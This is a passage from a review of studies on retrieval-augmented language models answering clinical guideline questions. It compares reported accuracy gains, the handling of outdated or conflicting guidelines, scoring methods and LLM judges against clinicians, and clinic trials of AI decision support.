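A stronger checker might not solve the problem. When GPT-5.4 judged the same claims with the same passages, it confirmed 82% of the real errors, but it also rejected 113 of the 235 correct claims.

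Masimov and colleagues report genuine errors in 1.7% of final answers. That figure covers only claims the checker still rejected at the end, so it leaves out every error the checker accepted. To estimate those, a doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the checker's verdicts, which gave an error rate of 3.2% (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%). Each answer had about seven accepted claims, so if the errors were spread at random, roughly one answer in five would contain at least one error (range 5% to 40%).

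The accepted errors that the doctor found were small departures from the guideline, such as a heart rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170. The errors that the checker caught were similar. Of the 59 distinct ones, 25 involved a wrong number, 14 involved the strength or logic of a recommendation, and only six cited a part of the guideline for something it did not contain. For a model as strong as GPT-5.4, fabrication may be less of a problem than slight inaccuracies, which are harder for a busy reader to notice.

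Whether citations make care safer depends on how doctors use them. Vladika and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which clinicians trusted AI recommendations much more when these were presented as separate claims linked to guidelines. That trust helps when the advice is right, but it could make a wrong answer with a real quotation more dangerous. Training may not be enough to protect against this. In a trial summarised by NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course could consult ChatGPT about invented cases, and those who received suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. That trial did not involve retrieval or citations, so it does not show how many of the errors the physicians would have caught with the guideline text beside each suggestion.

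## Why the findings on retrieval conflict

Giving a model the raw text of a hepatitis C guideline raised its accuracy by 24 points, while giving GPT-4o passages from a large mixed collection made its answers slightly less factual. The pooled odds ratio of 1.35 averages results that differ this much. The studies differed in their questions, models and scoring methods, and any of these differences could explain why their findings conflict.

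### Whether the text contains the answer

A question written from a guideline always has an answer in that guideline, but an exam or patient question may have no answer in the collection. If this explains the conflict, retrieval should help a lot with guideline questions and little with the others.

| Questions | Text the model could draw on | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' questions on hepatitis C, stroke and narrowed neck arteries | The guidelines on those diseases | Up 24 to 38 points |
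| Research questions (PubMedQA) | PubMed and other medical sources | Up 31 points |
| General medical exams | The same sources | Up 1.6 to 2.8 points |
| Cardiology exam | Cardiology guidelines and textbooks | Up 1 to 33 points, depending on the model |
| Patients' questions and exam cases | Mixed collection, 1.3% guidelines | Slightly down |
| German emergency cases | Guidelines | No improvement |

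The fairest comparison is between the research questions and the general exams, because GPT-3.5 answered both with the same sources. Retrieval improved its accuracy more than ten times as much on the research questions, although its accuracy on them was also lower to begin with.

All 14 models did better on the cardiology exam with retrieval, probably because guidelines and textbooks from the same specialty covered most of the questions. This shows that exam questions do not in themselves prevent retrieval from helping. The emergency cases are harder to explain, because the search found relevant guidelines but the answers still did not improve.

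The choice of questions can also favour retrieval. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, Liévin, Palepu and colleagues (2026) created RxQA, a set of 600 multiple-choice questions about medicines. They selected questions that Google's Gemini model had initially answered correctly only with the drug label, so access to labels was almost certain to help. They then tested AMIE, a medical system built on Gemini, and a group of primary care doctors.

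| | Without drug information | With drug information |
|---|---|---|
| AMIE, easier questions | 52.8% | 73.8% |
| Doctors, easier questions | 46.5% | 67.4% |
| AMIE, harder questions | 50.6% | 57.9% |
| Doctors, harder questions | 41.5% | 47.8% |

AMIE gained 21 points on the easier questions but only 7 on the harder ones, and the doctors also gained more on the easier ones. The harder questions probably required more reasoning about the label, which the text alone could not supply.

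### Whether better models gain less

Strong models generally gained less from retrieval than weak ones in the cardiology and oral cancer studies, partly because they had less room to improve. But a stronger model may also use the supplied text better. Suppose an old model scores 60% without a guideline and 70% with it, and a new one scores 80% and 92%. The new model gains 12 points and the old one gains 10, even though the new model had less room to improve.

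The published evidence lags behind the models now in use. Among the guideline studies described here, the newest models tested both with and without guideline text were GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, both from 2025. Retrieval helped older models most, such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini. These studies therefore can't show how much retrieval would add to a model released in 2026.

In a test by Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), reported in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, the stronger model did not consistently gain less. They wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about recommendations that had changed between editions of a guideline. Each question offered the current advice, the old advice, two other wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current advice 70.7% of the time and the old advice 15.1% of the time. GPT-4.1, an earlier model, did about as well,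 at 71.1% and 16.9%.

The team then let both models run their own searches with one of two sets of software tools, ToolUniverse or Biomni. These are the percentages of questions for which each model chose the current advice:

| Model | No search | ToolUniverse | Biomni |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 78.1 | 76.9 | 79.2 |
| GPT-5 | 79.7 | 85.3 | 76.6 |

GPT-5 had both the largest gain and the largest loss, so the effect of searching depended heavily on the search tools. Small differences in the test may matter as much. Without searching, GPT-5 scored 79.7% here and 70.7% in the main test, a larger difference than either tool made to its score.

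Liévin and colleagues found that the software around a model can become less useful as the model improves. AMIE's multi-step procedure for interviewing patients clearly helped Gemini 1.5 Flash but did little or nothing for the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. On RxQA, GPT-5 and other recent models did about as well as AMIE when given the drug labels directly. Those models still had the text, so this result is evidence only against elaborate procedures for using it.

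### Recommendations that have changed

Retrieval should help even the strongest model with advice issued after its training ended. Guan and colleagues found that accuracy declined gradually for newer guidelines, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff. They suggest that newer recommendations appear less often in the training text because fewer authors have cited them yet.

Models may also do reasonably well on guidelines published just after the cutoff, because a guideline often follows trials published years earlier. But they may have learned little about a guideline that came out shortly before their training ended. For a hospital, the cutoff date is therefore a poor indicator of how well a model will answer questions about a guideline.

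Models also often failed to match advice to the right edition. When Guan and colleagues asked about an older edition by year, accuracy was 25% to 54% of that for current editions. In another test, the researchers asked models whether they agreed with the old and new advice in each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from the old advice to the new at the right time for fewer than 4% of the guidelines tested. This matters most to someone reviewing past treatment, but it also suggests that models only loosely associate recommendations with dates.

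Outdated advice can look well supported. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of the cancer drug sacituzumab govitecan. The European Association of Urology removed its recommendations for the drug in 2025, after the US approval for urothelial cancer (cancer of the urinary tract lining) was withdrawn. A model trained on earlier text could still recommend the drug and cite evidence that was valid under the old guideline.

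Retrieval can give a model the new text, but the model must still apply it. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,709 changed recommendations in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*. They gave 14 models the old recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline. GPT-5 judged whether each response identified the change, was clinically correct and included everything important in the revision.

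| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Fully included the revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |

The scores in the table show that newer models can make better use of a guideline, which could offset some of the decline in gains. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model tested, was clinically wrong about 8% of the time. The scores do not measure the benefit of retrieval, because every model received the new text.

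Two clinicians reviewed 300 of Qwen3-4B's responses and found that 144 did not fully include the revision. They judged 61 of those clinically incorrect. The other 83 left something out but still gave acceptable advice.

Leaving old text in the prompt also risks outdated answers. Qwen3-4B retained outdated content in 10.7% of responses when the strength or certainty of a recommendation had changed, compared with 3.0% when the new guideline had added a recommendation. Instructing the model to prioritize the new evidence reduced outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3% overall, but did not significantly increase the share of complete answers. A hospital can avoid much of this problem by deleting superseded editions from its collection.

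Deleting old editions does not help when two current sources disagree. Guan and colleagues describe a case in which a model found the right guideline, then answered incorrectly after a web search added other documents. They attribute the error mainly to conflicting information. One case can't show how common such errors are. Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, reviewed 157 healthcare studies and found that only nine had tested how systems handled conflicting evidence.

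### What the scores measure

The same pair of answers can show no gain, a moderate gain or a very large one, depending on how they are scored. For example, NICE recommends dapagliflozin or empagliflozin with a DPP-4 inhibitor for the patient in the doctor's question, whose eGFR is 25. Without the guideline, the model might suggest only dapagliflozin, then add the DPP-4 inhibitor when given the text.

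| Score | Without the guideline | With the guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, with dapagliflozin as the only suitable option | Correct | Correct |
| Expert rating of completeness | Partial | Complete |
| Claims traceable to retrieved text | 0% | 100% |

The multiple-choice score does not reflect the improvement because the model never has to name the second drug. The traceability score overstates the improvement because the first answer had no retrieved text to trace. The expert rating comes closest to measuring what the doctor needs, but it depends on the expert noticing the omission.

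In the study by Zeng and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98%, 92% or 78% on the same responses, depending on whether the judge looked for recognition, correctness or completeness. A paper that reported only one of these figures could make the model look nearly perfect or unreliable.

Zhao and colleagues show how much the choice of measure varies across the field. Their review covers studies from January 2024 to May 2026, most of which used more than one kind of evaluation.

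| What researchers evaluated or used | Share of 157 studies |
|---|---|
| Human ratings | 59.9% |
| Retrieval, separately from the answer | 29.9% |
| Safety | 28.7% |
| Whether the answer followed from retrieved evidence | 26.1% |
| An LLM judge | 26.1% |
| Support for individual claims, sentences or citations | 14.0% |

About 70% of the studies did not score retrieval separately, so they can't show whether better passages raised accuracy. Zhao and colleagues also warn that researchers can reach conflicting conclusions if they treat faithfulness to the retrieved text, factual correctness and accurate citation as interchangeable.

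Differences in scoring probably explain the size of the reported gains better than they explain whether a study found a gain or harm. In the oral cancer study, flagged hallucinations fell much more than accuracy rose. But factuality, completeness and exam accuracy all declined in the expert evaluation that found harm, so a different choice among those measures would not have shown a gain.

### How reliable the judges are

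Researchers use LLM judges largely because human ratings are expensive. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026), a clinician's rating cost about $9.17 per response, while the most expensive LLM judge cost about 12 cents. The study compared five LLM judges with six Rwandan clinicians on answers to questions from community health workers. Local clinicians wrote some of the answers, and language models wrote the rest.

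The clinicians scored each answer from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, including agreement with medical consensus, omissions and possible harm. Pairs of raters discussed any scores that differed by more than one point. An LLM judge matched the clinicians on a criterion if its expected score was at least 95% likely to be within 0.2 points of theirs.

The last column gives the factor by which the odds of a higher score rose with each standard deviation of extra length.

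| Judge | Criteria matched, out of 11 | Effect of length on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 | 2.57 |
| MedGemma | 3 | 1.11 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 1.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 3.38 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 | 1.98 |
| Clinicians | | 1.20 |

GPT-5 graded answers much more harshly than the clinicians did, and Gemini graded them much more leniently. This matters more when readers compare percentages from studies that used different judges than when one judge scores answers both with and without retrieval, because a consistently harsh judge lowers both scores.

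A preference for long answers is a bigger problem because retrieval often changes answer length. In the oral cancer study, answers with retrieval were little more than half as long as those without it, so a judge that prefers long answers would understate the benefit of retrieval. In the oncology study, answers with retrieval contained more statements, so the same judge could overstate the benefit. Longer answers may deserve higher scores if they are more complete, but Claude and Gemini rewarded length far more than the clinicians did.

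Adding more LLM judges only partly solves the problem. The best combination of models matched the clinicians on five criteria, one more than Claude alone. Average agreement was 0.53 out of 1 between pairs of LLM judges but only 0.22 between an LLM judge and a clinician. Several LLM judges can therefore agree on a score that a clinician would reject.

The clinicians were also an imperfect standard. Their average agreement with one another was 0.32, and they favoured human-written answers more strongly than any LLM judge favoured answers from its own model family. Some of the mismatch between the LLM judges and the clinicians may therefore reflect the clinicians' biases.

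Other studies are more encouraging. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (2026) found that a judge closely reproduced physicians' assessments of answers to patients' questions about medical procedures. *Artificial Authority* (2026), a review of LLM judges in healthcare, describes a GPT-4o judge whose average error on a scale from 0 to 3 fell from 1.20 to 0.62 as researchers refined its prompt with scored examples and detailed guidance. The Rwandan study gave its judges four scored examples but did not refine the prompt, so its results may understate how well a judge can perform with a refined prompt.

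An LLM judge should still be checked on the kinds of answers it will score. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues (2026) found that judges' verdicts on French medical questions depended on what had generated the answer. A judge that agrees with doctors about one model's answers may do worse with another's, or when retrieval changes the style of the answers. Researchers could check for this by having clinicians score a sample of answers from each condition. In the review by Zhao and colleagues, only 15 of the 41 studies with an LLM judge reported any measure to control its bias.

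### Evidence from clinics and simulated consultations

Test questions can't show whether a system changes patients' care. Only 17 of the 157 studies in the review went beyond offline testing to trials with users, prospective studies or use in practice.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of AI Consult, a system used at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. AI Consult used GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes during a visit and warn them of possible mistakes. Penda randomly gave about half of its clinicians access. The analysis covered 20,589 visits with AI Consult and 18,990 without it.

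Independent physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from. The team also had GPT-4.1 rate the visits. These are the relative reductions in errors during the main study period, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Type of error | Physicians' ratings | GPT-4.1's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9–24.2%) | 19.4% (15.5–23.2%) |
| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8–18.3%) | 21.5% (19.4–23.7%) |

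The physicians' figures imply that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to 49%. GPT-4.1's ratings showed a considerably larger effect on treatment, which is another reason not to rely on an LLM judge alone. It is not clear that patients benefited from the improvement in recorded care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, which was not a significant difference.

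The study is good evidence that the whole system reduced errors, although OpenAI funded it and employed several of its authors. GPT-4o's prompt included a summary of relevant guidelines, local information, and examples of warnings, while the comparison group received no AI advice. The study does not isolate the effect of retrieval, because no group used the same system without the guideline summary.

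How clinicians used the system also mattered. Treatment errors fell by only 4.3% in the first month, which was not significant. Penda made the software faster during that month and then began coaching clinicians to act on its warnings. The reduction in the main period was about three times as large. Before Penda used language models, a system of fixed decision trees, introduced alongside other quality work, had helped raise adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90%.

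In the main AMIE experiment, AMIE and 21 primary care doctors consulted with patient actors by text chat in 100 invented cases, with three visits per case. AMIE retrieved entire guideline documents and used Gemini's capacity for long prompts to process hundreds of pages. Specialists who did not know which plans came from AMIE judged its treatments consistent with guidelines in 97% of cases at the third visit, compared with 79% for the doctors.

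Access to guidelines can't explain this difference, because the doctors had the same documents. AMIE may have read them more thoroughly, written more precise plans or reasoned better about the cases. The doctors worked in Canada and India, so they may also have been less familiar with the British guidance. Liévin and colleagues separately compared versions of AMIE using automatic scores and concluded that its guideline retrieval and reasoning were valuable, but the experiment with doctors did not test AMIE without those features.

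To isolate the effect of retrieval in a clinic, researchers would need to give two groups of clinicians the same model, instructions and warnings, and supply guideline text to only one group's system. They should also use some outcomes that do not depend on a rater's opinion. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (2026) uses such outcomes by comparing testing and treatment decisions with laboratory results for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia.

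If the guideline text reduced treatment errors from 49% of visits to 46%, such a trial would need ratings for about 4,300 visits in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is roughly 1.5 times the number of visits that physicians rated in Nairobi, and the trial would need even more because visits to the same clinician tend to have similar results.
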